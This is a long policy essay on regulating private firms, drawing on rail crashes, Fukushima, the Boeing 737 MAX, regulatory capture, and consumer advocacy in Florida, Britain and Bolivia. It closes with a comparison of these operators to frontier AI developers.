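Drivers were already passing signal SN109 at red under state ownership, before Railtrack took over in 1994. But Railtrack had five years of warnings and did not fix the problem. The government's railway inspectorate, which was supposed to oversee Railtrack, had too few staff for its workload. A department within Railtrack wrote the safety standards, so the company would have to pay for any stricter standard it set. Maxwell, who worked in that department, recalls that it separated from Railtrack because of the crash. Britain also set up an independent body to investigate rail accidents.

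Cullen found it reasonable that the train operator had decided in 1998 not to fit automatic train protection, which brakes a train if its driver misses a red signal. According to Evans, such systems cost far more than the value usually placed on the lives they save, because drivers rarely make this mistake. Legislators in Britain and the United States have nevertheless made train protection compulsory.

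This may be a real case of citizens' influence, since the law made firms buy equipment they would probably not have chosen themselves. But collisions and derailments caused only about 8% of deaths on British railways from 2000 to 2009, excluding trespassers and suicides. Voters who saw that figure might prefer to spend the money on level crossings, where almost 40% of the deaths occurred.

### What Hatfield showed about contractors

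On 17 October 2000, an express train from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield at 185 km/h. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. The rail had broken up because of rolling contact fatigue, in which the repeated pressure of wheels cracks the steel. British Rail's research centre had studied this problem in the 1970s. Ten months before the crash, a letter had warned that Railtrack's track standard did not guard against it.

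Railtrack paid contractors to maintain its track. The official investigation found that Balfour Beatty, the contractor at Hatfield, had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty. Building magazine reported that Balfour Beatty was fined £10 million, later reduced to £7.5 million.

Railtrack had handed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to its contractors, so it had trouble judging their work. Kemp, in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, quotes the local manager for quality standards telling investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety." The job description specified excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety. A better contract would not have helped Railtrack much if nobody there could tell whether the contractor was following it.

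Kemp, an engineer, puts much of the blame on the way the government divided up the railway. Rail cracks depend on the weight of trains, the design of their suspension and the shape of the rail, and after the division different companies decided these things. No single person or organisation was accountable for the safety of the whole. But he acknowledges that British Rail had not considered this kind of cracking either when it ordered trains. He also points out that air travel is very safe although airlines, airports and air traffic control are often separate organisations.

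Railtrack collapsed after Hatfield, and Network Rail, which has no private shareholders, took over the track. It replaced and ground far more rail than either of its predecessors, with a large increase in public subsidy. But some gaps in knowledge remained. After a train derailed at Grayrigg in 2007, investigators found that Network Rail had "an incomplete understanding" of how to design, inspect and maintain part of its points, according to SHP Online.

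Hatfield is also a reason for caution about Evans's figures. Neglected track may take years to break, because the previous owner's maintenance can keep it sound for some time. Evans's British data end in 2003.

In the United States, railways' finances may have affected safety more than ownership did. The railways were already private, and in the 1960s many were short of money and let their track decay, which led to more derailments. Safety improved after the government let them set their own prices. Evans cites the economist Ian Savage, who thinks that higher profits paid for new track and that a stronger safety regulator made sure the railways invested.

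### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), an investor-owned utility, ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The plant's main safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Staff moved regularly between the agency and other parts of the ministry, so an official who was strict with the industry might soon have to work on expanding it.

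After the disaster, Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012. It described a series of decisions that the regulators and TEPCO had put off or avoided.

In the early 1990s, a second official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electric power. It told the operators they did not need to, then asked them to write the justification for this decision.

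After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC required American plants to prepare for fires and explosions that could destroy large parts of a site. The Japanese safety agency learned of these measures but did not pass them on to the operators. The parliamentary commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

By 2006, both the agency and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, while the ground around four of the six reactors was about 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked for more study instead of building defences, and TEPCO did not tell the agency about the figure until 7 March 2011.

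Four days later, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled most of the emergency generators. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The damage cost far more than TEPCO could pay, and the state took control of the company in 2012.

In September 2012 Japan set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission with its own legal powers, to keep safety regulation apart from promotion of the industry. The United States had created the NRC for the same reason. But Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had already been outside the ministry, and it had still let the operators write its justifications. The parliamentary commission also found that the regulators lacked expertise and depended on the industry for it. Separation alone would not have given them engineers who could challenge TEPCO's. In 2014 the new authority absorbed an organisation of technical specialists,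 which addressed the lack of expertise more directly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether new aircraft are safe enough to fly in the United States, can appoint a manufacturer's own employees to check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work under the supervision of a few dozen FAA staff. The arrangement saves the government from hiring many engineers, and Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone. However, Boeing paid these employees and decided their promotions.

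In a September 2020 report, Democratic majority staff of the House of Representatives' transportation committee reconstructed what went wrong with the 737 MAX. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new model without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training became necessary.

The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training, so they proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.

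In 2016, Boeing changed MCAS so that it also worked at low speeds and could move the tail surface about four times as far. The system relied on a single sensor. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the change, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international panel of aviation regulators later concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently.

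On 29 October 2018, faulty sensor readings triggered Boeing's MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the lifetime of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and Europe followed. On 12 March, the FAA said it had no basis to ground it. On 13 March, President Trump announced that the United States would ground it too, and the FAA cited new evidence from the crash.

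The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, so it is less independent of the government than the NRC was in those years, but pressure from political leaders does not explain its approval of MCAS. The FAA had few engineers of its own, so it depended on Boeing and therefore had trouble catching the company's mistakes. Evaluators could become similarly dependent on AI developers who pay them to test their models.

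Congress had pressed the FAA for years to delegate more of its oversight, most recently in a law that took effect 24 days before the Lion Air crash. Delegation kept the cost of oversight low, and few voters would have heard of it.

Some dispute that delegation was the problem. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was sound and worth keeping. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. A regulator with more staff can still be deceived, but it is more likely to notice. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems, and gave the agency a say in which of their employees could act on its behalf.

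A regulator may be too close to the government, too close to the firm, or too ignorant of the technology. Fukushima and the MAX show why it helps to distinguish these weaknesses. Fixed terms and a separate budget protect a regulator from ministers, but they would not have helped the FAA understand what MCAS could do. Hiring more engineers would have helped with that, but it would not protect a regulator whose minister wants the industry to grow.

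### How capture works and how to detect it

Firms can capture a regulator without bribing it. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five firms $20 million and benefit 50 million people by $4 each. The rule is worth having, because its total benefit of $200 million is twice its total cost. But each firm would spend millions to stop it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend $4. The regulator then hears from the firms' engineers and lawyers every week and almost never hears from the public.

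The hope of a job with the firm can have a similar effect, as in Martimort's model. Retired officials from Japan's economy ministry often took posts with the electricity companies. Officials who come from the industry may share its assumptions. A regulator that relies on the firm's information can also come to see each problem as the firm does, and its officials may sincerely believe that the firm is right.

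Thatcher looked for signs of capture in his study of European regulators. He examined court cases and counted how many senior regulators came from private firms or left for them, and how often competition authorities blocked mergers.

| | Britain | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior regulators who came from the private sector | 22 of 31 | 5 of 19 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 40 |
| Senior regulators who left for the private sector | 13 of 14 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 16 |
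| Mergers blocked, 1990–2000 | 39 of 2,490 | Minister decides | 37 of 15,594 | 5 of 4,171 |

The British regulators had by far the closest ties to business, and firms rarely took them to court, both of which are possible signs of capture. Yet the British authorities blocked a larger share of mergers than the German or Italian ones, although the countries counted cases differently. Thatcher called his evidence mixed and found that it partly supported the view that regulators often act in the interests of firms.

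Each sign also has an innocent explanation. People from the industry bring expertise, which Japan's regulators badly lacked. Firms may not sue a regulator because its decisions are good. An authority may block few mergers because companies don't attempt the worst ones, though Thatcher doubted that large firms would hold back in this way. He thought small budgets or informal deals might also explain the figures.

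A more direct test is to compare what a regulator knew with what it did. The Japanese agency knew for years that a tsunami could cut the power at Fukushima and did not order any defences. The FAA had an estimate of 15 more MAX crashes and let the plane keep flying. These facts are stronger evidence than anyone's career history, but investigators needed internal documents to establish them and got those only after people had died. Regular outside audits could apply the same test earlier.

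Comparing regulators that face the same decision also helps. When China and Europe grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did, the public could see that the manufacturer's home regulator was slower. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the FAA said it was waiting for data. But the FAA had to explain why it acted later than other regulators, which rarely happens when only one regulator oversees an industry.

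### Why averages miss rare disasters

Hausman's and Evans's figures mostly cover frequent, small events, but the public worries most about rare, large ones. Hausman acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she has to assume that a reactor with fewer small problems is also less likely to have a disaster.

The number of minor accidents and the risk of a disaster can move in opposite directions. Suppose a plant has 10 minor accidents a year, each of which kills one person, and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would kill 10,000. Expected deaths are 10 + 1 = 11 a year. A new owner halves the minor accidents but lets the chance of a disaster rise to 1 in 1,000, so expected deaths rise to 5 + 10 = 15 a year. But there is a 99% chance that no disaster happens in the next ten years, in which case anyone counting accidents would conclude that the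 new owner had made the plant safer.

Fukushima Daiichi had run for 40 years without a major accident, and none of Hausman's four measures would have shown the danger from a tsunami. The Onagawa plant, further up the coast, was also privately owned and had the same regulators. It survived the same tsunami largely because its owner had decided decades earlier to build it on higher ground. Annual safety statistics would not have revealed this difference between the two operators' decisions.

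The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) discusses using near misses, equipment failures and audits as early warnings. But reports of minor incidents may be incomplete, and the number of reports can fall because staff have stopped reporting. Databases can also omit many events. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* notes that French operators report about 12,000 events a year, of which 600 to 800 count as significant for safety. Few if any of them appear in the main international database.

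Checking whether safeguards exist and work comes closer to measuring the risk of a disaster than counting past accidents does. An inspector can find out how high a sea wall is, or how many sensors a flight-control system uses, without waiting for an accident.

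## How citizens can influence a regulated private firm

How much a country should spend on raising a sea wall depends partly on engineering, but also on how much people mind the risk of a flood and whether decision-makers have to take notice of them.

### Would the firm have acted differently?

Citizens have influence over a firm if it would have acted differently had they wanted something different after seeing the facts. Suppose a water company plans to replace 100 kilometres of old pipe, holds ten public meetings and then replaces 100 kilometres. Whether the meetings had any influence depends on what the company would have done if everyone there had asked for 200, which attendance figures don't show. If it would have replaced 150, the meetings had some influence. If it would still have replaced 100, they had none, however carefully the company listened.

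It is hard to tell whether citizens influenced a firm, because nobody can observe what the firm would have done otherwise. Cases where the public and the firm wanted different things are the most informative, because an outcome that pleases the public is then less likely to be a coincidence. It also helps to compare places where citizens had a formal way to take part with places where they did not.

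### From the voter to the firm

Citizens influence a regulated firm mostly indirectly. The legislature has to act on a change in what voters want, then the regulator, and then the firm.

Suppose most citizens come to want safer reactors. Suppose also that the legislature has a 50% chance of changing the law, the regulator then has an 80% chance of tightening its rules as the legislature intended, and the firm then has a 75% chance of changing what it does at the plant. The chance that the citizens get what they want is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 30%. A better regulator could raise this to at most 37.5% if the other two chances stayed the same.

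The first step is weak because people vote on many issues at once and firms can also pressure legislators. Florida avoided part of this problem when its voters elected the state's three utility commissioners directly. Since 1979 the governor has appointed the commissioners, now five, from a list of nominees, and the state senate has to confirm them. Integrity Florida (2020), a campaign group, quotes a former legislator who called both the commission and the legislature "bought and paid for by the utilities of Florida." This is a critic's accusation and doesn't measure the utilities' influence. If it were true, the utilities would be blocking voters at two steps.

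A statute can also go out of date. The energy regulator Ofgem kept putting consumers' bills first for years after British ministers began to want more renewable electricity. A regulator may lack the will or the knowledge to do what its statute requires, as in Japan before Fukushima and at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before the 737 MAX crashes. Finally, a firm may know so much more than its regulator that it can talk the regulator out of an order, as FirstEnergy may have done at Davis-Besse.

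Sometimes every step works, as it seems to have done when legislators made automatic train protection compulsory.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators can also influence a regulator without changing the law, by questioning its officials or threatening its budget. Many scholars once thought that Congress neglected its agencies because it held few inquiries. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) replied that Congress might be relying on complaints, which it called "fire alarms", rather than on its own inquiries, or "police patrols". Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that nobody minds, whereas a complaint leads them straight to an angry constituent, who may be grateful for the help.

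Officials who expect a complaint may avoid the decision that would cause it, so citizens can have influence without complaining. Congress also influences who can complain. As Bawn points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, Congress can make it easier for chosen groups to reach an agency. It might, for example, give them a right to appear at hearings or pay for their lawyer.

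Whether alarms reflect citizens' wishes depends on who raises them. Spiller warns that interest groups are biased monitors that provide information only when it benefits them. A competitor may complain about a good decision, and nobody may complain about a bad one if everyone who understands it benefits from it. Spiller cites research, some of it his own, suggesting that politicians therefore prefer to hear from many groups with different interests. If a power company calls a safety rule ruinous and an environmental group calls it too weak, a committee learns more than it would from either alone.

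Alarms, which rely on complaints, work worst for rare disasters, because the first complaint anyone notices may come after the accident. Congress's auditors investigated Davis-Besse after the company had found the cavity, and the House committee reported on the 737 MAX after 346 people had died. Patrols, or routine inspections, could find such problems earlier, but a legislator wins few votes for an inspection that turns up nothing, and each can hope a colleague will do the work.

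Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that Congress is poorly designed for oversight, but that its oversight significantly affects what agencies do. If so, a congressional hearing is well worth having, but citizens cannot be sure of getting one.

### What courts can do

A court reviewing a regulator's decision checks whether the regulator stayed within its powers, followed a fair procedure and came to a conclusion that a reasonable body could reach. The court doesn't consider whether citizens like the result, but its review still helps them indirectly because it can force the regulator to obey the statute their representatives passed.

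Courts work best for someone with a definite loss, such as a firm that has to pay a fine. Scott, in *Accountability in the Regulatory State*, notes that they are weak at controlling decisions that affect the public as a whole but make little difference to any individual. For example, if a decision slightly raises a million people's risk of an accident, few of them would find it worth paying a lawyer.

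Court cases can weaken elected politicians' control over a regulator. In the 1990s the telephone company BT went to court to stop Oftel, the British telecommunications regulator, from introducing new controls on anti-competitive conduct, and lost. The Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, later criticised the same powers for making the head of Oftel "prosecutor, judge and jury". He replied that "the people who matter, the judges, have denied all of that." The judges had decided whether his powers were lawful, not whether they were wise, but he could still use the ruling to dismiss the MPs' criticism.

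### Whether unelected regulators are legitimate

In the 1990s, the Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone made an influential argument for accepting the decisions of regulators that voters barely control. He argued that elections are only one source of legitimacy and that politicians facing an election are bad at keeping long-term promises. In his view, an expert body can make decisions legitimately if the legislature gives it a clear and limited aim, it publishes its reasons, and courts can review its work. He limited this defence to tasks that can make people better off overall, such as controlling a monopoly. He thought elected politicians should keep making the decisions that mainly take from some people to give to others.

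But most regulatory decisions do some of both. The rail regulator's plan to end through ticketing at some stations might have saved the railway money, but it would have inconvenienced passengers there. A nuclear safety rule raises everyone's electricity bill and mostly benefits the people who live near the reactor.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes stricter limits in his 2018 book *Unelected Power*. Roughly, he would let a legislature delegate to a truly independent agency only if it can state a goal clearly enough to tell whether the agency is meeting it, if the public's preferences are fairly settled, and if politicians would struggle to keep their promises without the agency. Even then, he argues, the agency should not make major choices about values or about who gains and loses.

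Delegating water prices to a regulator comes fairly close to passing these tests, but delegating reactor safety is harder to justify. Engineers can estimate how much a stronger vessel head would reduce the chance of an accident, but how much people should pay for that reduction is a question of values, which Tucker thinks the legislature should answer first. Legislatures often prefer vague wording, which leaves the question to the regulator. Tucker's condition that preferences be settled also makes it harder to justify delegating decisions about a new technology, because people have not yet made up their minds about it.

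Scott, a legal scholar, puts less weight on a single line of responsibility up to a minister and Parliament. He thinks that line was often a fiction, and that many overlapping checks can provide much of the same accountability. Before privatisation, BT answered mainly to a minister. Afterwards it answered to Oftel, shareholders, competitors and customers, while Oftel had to justify itself to BT, BT's rivals, ministers, auditors and the courts. Under what Scott calls interdependence, each of them had information, money or authority that others needed, so they constantly had to explain themselves to one another.

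Scott also describes redundancy, in which several bodies could each catch the same failure. A privately run British prison had an on-site official, called the controller, who could penalise the company for breaking its contract. The controller worked beside the prison's director every day and might come to see things the director's way. But an inspectorate, an ombudsman, auditors and the courts also examined the prison, and Scott thinks at least one of them would probably notice if that happened.

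Scott acknowledges that such systems have weaknesses. One powerful firm may dominate all the others, and it is hard to tell when another layer of checking is a waste of money. If a firm hides the same fact from several overseers, they can all fail. More regulators would not have helped at Fukushima if they had all relied on the plant's owner, TEPCO, for its tsunami estimate.

Overlapping checks are better at catching misconduct than at passing on what citizens want. BT could answer to a dozen bodies without any of them considering what most voters thought about telephones. Scott says that these networks are often opaque and leave little room for broad participation. Tucker's approach gives citizens more influence where it matters most, because elected politicians would make the choices about values, but it depends on politicians being willing to make them.

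### What citizens had under nationalisation

Citizens had little influence over the nationalised industries either, so this is a less serious loss than if they had controlled them. Consumer committees were supposed to hold the public corporations to account on behalf of customers. But the corporations' boards depended on ministers for their investment and their jobs, and ministers preferred to steer them in private.

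Customers could do little to influence the telephone service, as its long waiting lists show. Demand was plain, but the Treasury wanted the revenue. Well-organised groups such as coal miners had more influence.

Ministers used to be able to give an order when the public was angry enough, but in 1995 the transport secretary could not do so over through tickets. The controls that replaced such orders are weaker, but outsiders can more easily see who is using them.

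### A lawyer for Florida's customers

Citizens can also try to influence the regulator or the firm directly, most simply by responding to a consultation on a regulator's draft decision. Anyone may respond, but few households can say anything useful about a utility's cost of capital, while the utility can assign a team of economists to the question. Respondents also cannot force the regulator to change its decision.

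A statutory consumer body has paid staff to represent customers. *Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida* (Littlechild, 2006) cites a list showing that 33 American states had created an office to represent utility customers by 1994. Florida set up its Office of Public Counsel in 1974, when bills were rising fast. A committee of the legislature appoints the Public Counsel, who must be a lawyer and who can see the regulatory commission's files, ask it to open a case and challenge its decisions. In the early 2000s the office had about 15 staff and $2.5 million a year, while the commission had 386 authorised posts and about $27 million.

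In a negotiated settlement, a utility and its customers' representatives agree on terms and ask the commission to approve them, so that the commission doesn't have to decide the case itself. Both sides save the cost of a hearing and avoid the risk of losing it. Florida's commission usually schedules a hearing about five months after a case opens, and serious bargaining usually starts in the fourth month, once both sides have filed their evidence. The commission has nearly always approved the resulting settlement. Florida's Office of Public Counsel, which represents customers, has negotiated large price cuts this way despite its small size.

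Littlechild, a British economist and former electricity regulator, examined 93 reviews of whether a company was earning too much. The reviews covered electricity, gas and telephones from 1976 to 2002.

| Earnings reviews in Florida, 1976–2002 | Settled with the Public Counsel | Other reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 29 | 64 |
| Average cut in the company's revenue | $49.6m | $6.7m |
| Total cut | $1,438m | $429m |
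| Share of all cuts by value | 77% | 23% |

These figures count a one-off refund as a quarter of a permanent cut of the same size. The settled cuts were on average seven times larger than the others, but this doesn't prove that the settlements caused them. The Public Counsel had little reason to spend scarce time on small cases, and both sides would want credit for a large cut. Littlechild doesn't draw a conclusion about cause from these figures, though he sees reason to believe that the cuts would otherwise have been smaller or later.

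The largest cut in the table's right-hand column is a reason for caution, because it shows that the commission could evidently be tough on a company without a settlement. In 1988, after the Public Counsel and the telephone company Southern Bell failed to reach a settlement, the commission ordered a cut worth about $290 million on the same scale, by some margin the largest it had ever ordered.

Companies' requests for higher prices raise the same problem. In the six that the Public Counsel settled, the company got on average 35% of the increase it had asked for, compared with 52% in the other 76. Littlechild notes that the Public Counsel may have bargained well or may have picked the weakest requests. The settled requests were also much smaller than the others.

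In *The bird in hand*, Littlechild (2009) looked more closely at electricity, where he credits settlements with rate reductions worth over $3 billion. He concludes that these reductions were larger or came sooner than they would have otherwise. This is the best evidence here that a direct route can change what a private firm does. However, it shows the influence of an official acting for customers, a job one man held for more than 25 years. That official could safely assume that customers wanted lower bills, but on a question that divides customers, an advocate has to guess what they want or choose between them.

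### Who gets to settle

Settlement talks are confidential, so customers cannot see what their representative gave up. In 2013 the Public Counsel signed a settlement with Duke Energy over two nuclear plants, one closed and one never built, that customers were still paying for. WFSU (2013), a public broadcaster, reported that several other consumer advocates urged the commission to delay its decision and hear more from customers.

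A company may also settle without the public's representative. In August 2025 Florida Power & Light proposed a settlement that would raise its base rates. Groups representing industrial power users and retailers joined it, but the Public Counsel, Walt Trierweiler, did not (WUWF, 2025). *Watchdog says Florida utility settlement benefits special interests* (Ritchie, 2025) quotes his complaint that "very large customers" had made the deal for their own benefit. Trierweiler's office and some consumer groups filed a competing settlement, but the commission's chairman dismissed it in September, according to *'Counter proposal' nixed in FPL rate case* (WUWF, 2025). The office could still argue against the company's deal at the hearing. But its earlier success had depended on companies wanting its signature, and its position is weaker if they can get enough signatures from others.

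Large customers have the same advantage in these talks that firms have in lobbying a regulator. A 2% cut saves a factory with a $50 million electricity bill $1 million, enough to pay for a good lawyer, while a household that spends $2,000 saves $40. Even a public advocate may lean towards large customers. Littlechild cites research by Guy Holburn and Spiller, who expect industrial users to have more influence over consumer advocates than households do.

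Future customers are also missing from the negotiations. *A study of the negotiated-settlement practice in regulation* uses Florida data to estimate what each side was trying to achieve. It finds that the advocate gave more weight to the immediate change in rates than to the average price customers would pay later, and that the companies gave more weight to the immediate change than to their future revenue.

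### Customer panels in Britain

British water regulators tried to involve customers in the price reviews that ended in 2014. Eva Heims and Martin Lodge compare the attempt in Scotland with the one in England and Wales in a chapter of *Regulatory agencies under challenge* (Eyre, Heims and colleagues, 2016).

| | Scotland | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | One, owned by the state | Regional monopolies, mostly private |
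| Who represented customers | The Customer Forum, which negotiated with the company | A challenge group for each company |
| What the regulator did | Supplied information and signalled that it was willing to accept a deal | Kept its distance |
| What happened to the agreements | The regulator accepted the agreement | The regulator revised most of them |

The Customer Forum had more influence because the regulator was prepared to accept what the Forum agreed with Scottish Water. The regulator also gave the Forum's members briefing notes with facts they could use in bargaining. The process produced a new kind of research into what customers wanted, which matters because few people have a firm view on how much to spend on sewers until someone explains the options. Some observers thought the settlement was tougher on Scottish Water than the regulator had planned. If they are right, the Forum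 passes the test, although Heims and Lodge give no figure for the difference.

In England and Wales, the regulator, Ofwat, mostly changed the terms that customer groups and companies had agreed, usually making them tougher on the companies. Customers may well have gained, but because of Ofwat rather than their own representatives. People who had spent months on the process were disappointed, and some doubted it had been worth the effort.

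The comparison can't show that a panel would have as much influence over a private company as the Forum had over Scottish Water. Scottish Water has no private shareholders, so a lower price did not take money from investors who might invest elsewhere. Scotland also had only one company to regulate, while Ofwat had many.

Heims and Lodge think that customer bodies will always face a tension between influence and representativeness. A small group that studies a company's accounts for a year can bargain with it, but its members end up knowing far more than the customers they speak for and may no longer think like them.

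### Whether safety is open to citizens

Nearly all of this evidence concerns money. For example, Florida's Public Counsel signed a settlement about a nuclear outage that limited the costs the company could recover from customers. The office also won agreements on service quality that required telephone companies to pay customers for failures such as taking more than 48 hours to restore a line. In Scotland, the drinking water and environmental regulators advised on the price review but did not belong to the Customer Forum.

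Part of the reason is that US law gives the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authority over reactor safety, so a state's consumer advocate has no safety standard to bargain over. People near a reactor can ask the NRC for a hearing on a licence, and anyone can petition it to act against a plant. But both routes only let people make an argument, usually a technical one, that the NRC is free to reject, which is more like answering a consultation than negotiating a settlement.

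There are also good reasons not to bargain over safety the way Florida bargains over bills. Suppose a power company with 2 million customers offers to postpone a $20 million inspection and cut each customer's bill by $10. The delay raises the chance of a $10 billion accident that year from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. The extra expected loss is $30 million, or $15 per customer, which is more than the $10 each customer saves. But an advocate judged by this year's bills could present the delay as a victory, and there is a 99.6% chance that no accident would occur that year to discredit the claim.

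A consumer body also represents the wrong group for this purpose. An accident can hurt people who live near the plant but buy their electricity from another company, and they have no part in the talks. They could influence how much risk the law allows without anyone bargaining over individual inspections. For instance, a panel of ordinary people could hear from engineers and recommend a limit to the legislature. Neither the Florida nor the British experiments included such a panel.

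### How protesters ended a water contract in Cochabamba

In September 1999 the Bolivian government gave a private consortium, Aguas del Tunari, a 40-year contract to run water and sewage services in the city of Cochabamba. The American engineering company Bechtel owned the firm that led the consortium. An earlier attempt to privatise the service had attracted no bidders, and this time there was only one. The government then negotiated the terms, which required the consortium to pay down the public utility's debts and invest in a dam and aqueduct that looked unprofitable.

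The consortium started work in November and raised prices in January. Bechtel put the average increase at 35%, while a study by the former public operator put it at 51%. Bechtel claimed that the poorest customers paid 10% more and the richest over 100% more. The Democracy Center, a group critical of the company, calculated that the increases were much more even.

Protests began at once. A civic committee demanded new terms, and then a broader coalition demanded an end to the contract. After violent protests in February, the government reversed the price increase, but the protests continued and grew in April. Six people died, according to Spiller's account. The government cancelled the contract that month and gave up on privatising the service.

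The protesters clearly had influence, since neither the company nor the government had wanted to end the contract. It is less clear whether the result reflected what most people in Cochabamba would have wanted after seeing the facts. According to Spiller, many protesters feared that the company would take over private wells and farmers' water, which the contract did not cover. Others in the coalition had different interests. Coca growers were already in conflict with the government over its campaign to destroy their crops. Drivers who sold water from trucks, at about ten times the price of piped water, stood to lose business if the pipes reached more homes.

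Because of these interests, the case may be one of third-party opportunism, but outsiders had good reason to distrust a deal that the government had negotiated in private with the only bidder. On 3 September 1999, a newspaper reported that a committee for the defence of water had complained of secrecy and asked the government to publish the real prices before completing the deal. When the rumours spread the following year, neither the government nor the company could easily disprove them.

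### Commitment with and without the public

The Cochabamba case supports Sappington and Stiglitz's warning that giving the public a direct say can weaken commitment. The consortium lost its 40-year contract after seven months, which would presumably worry the next investor considering a Bolivian water system. Heims and Lodge likewise expect international investors to dislike customer negotiations that make a regulator's decisions less predictable.

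The people of Cochabamba had no formal say over the contract, but leaving them out did not protect it. A government may find it hard to keep a promise that most of the public has never accepted. Suppose an investor can choose between two 40-year contracts. The first pays £70 million a year, but because the government agreed it in secret, there is a 5% chance each year that protests will end it. The second pays £65 million a year on terms that customers helped to negotiate, which lowers the yearly chance to 1%. The first has about a 13% chance of lasting 40 years and the second about 67%, so a careful investor might well accept the lower payment.

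Those percentages are invented, and giving the public a say could also make a contract less secure if people can reopen it whenever they like. Customers who help set the terms and then leave them alone for an agreed period are much less of a threat to an investor than customers who can demand a change every year.

According to Littlechild, one benefit of settlements for Florida's utilities was that the other parties made commitments the commission had no power to impose. An advocate who signs a deal gives up some freedom to attack it and would lose credibility by denouncing it soon afterwards. In 2025 the Public Counsel did not sign Florida Power & Light's proposed deal, so his office remained free to fight it.

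## How frontier AI developers differ from older regulated operators

Water companies, railways and nuclear reactors are few in number, their equipment stays in place, and their technology usually changes slowly enough for a rule to last. Regulators rely on features like these, and frontier AI developers have only some of them.

| Feature | Does it hold for frontier AI developers? | Effect on costs |
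|---|---|---|
| Large fixed assets | For data centres, but not for models or staff | Raises intervention cost, because copies of a model can escape an order |
| Few firms | At the frontier, but not behind it | Lowers the total oversight cost, but raises each firm's share |
| Slow technology | No | Raises oversight cost, because rules and tests soon need revising |
| Measurable output | Only in part | Raises both, because danger is hard to measure and so hard to prove |
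| A licence needed to operate | Not for the American developers so far | Raises both, because there are no conditions to enforce |
| Experts outside the firms | Some, but few | Raises both, because the regulator depends on what the firm tells it |

### Data centres stay put, but models can move

Frontier developers depend on heavy equipment. Nearly all of the $895 billion Anthropic has committed to spend is for computing and infrastructure, and a government can find a data centre as easily as a reservoir. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that computing hardware is much easier for policymakers to track than models, which anyone with a copy can reproduce.

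A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a computer file that can be copied. A regulator can order a reactor shut because it is in one place, but an order to withdraw a model works only if nobody outside the firm has the weights. If the developer has published them or a thief has taken them, other people can keep running the model and can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Much of a developer's knowledge is also in the heads of its researchers, who can take it to a rival or another country.

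Governments therefore differ in what they can do. A government with the data centres on its territory could cut off their power. Australia's planned rules would apply to frontier companies that want to operate there, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), so the government's main threat is to shut a company out of the Australian market. That could be expensive for the company but would not stop an AI system running elsewhere from reaching an Australian website.

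Mobility also weakens a firm's usual reason for wanting an independent regulator. The reservoir's owners could not move it, so they needed protection from government opportunism. The owner of a data centre is just as exposed, but a company whose most valuable property is a file it can move has less to fear from any one government.

### Few firms at the frontier, and more behind it

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten frontier developers in the United States. A regulator could get to know each one well, which would lower the cost of intervention. But with so few firms, each would pay a large share of the regulator's fixed costs.

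The number of frontier developers stays small only because the frontier keeps moving. Ball expects any capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly 12 months, as training methods improve and computing gets cheaper. If that pace continued, a capability that cost $1 billion to develop would cost $100 million a year later and $10 million the year after, which many companies can afford. Reactors have never become cheaper nearly this fast, so nuclear regulators have not had to oversee many new operators every two years.

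Monitoring frontier developers is still useful because it gives a government early warning of what many others will soon be able to do. But even a regulator that controls five firms perfectly only gives the rest of society more time before others develop the same capabilities.

### Rules and tests that go out of date

A meter shows how much electricity a power station has produced, and an inspector can measure how much steel is left in a reactor vessel. Lawmakers who wanted a similar measure for AI settled on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A 2024 California bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

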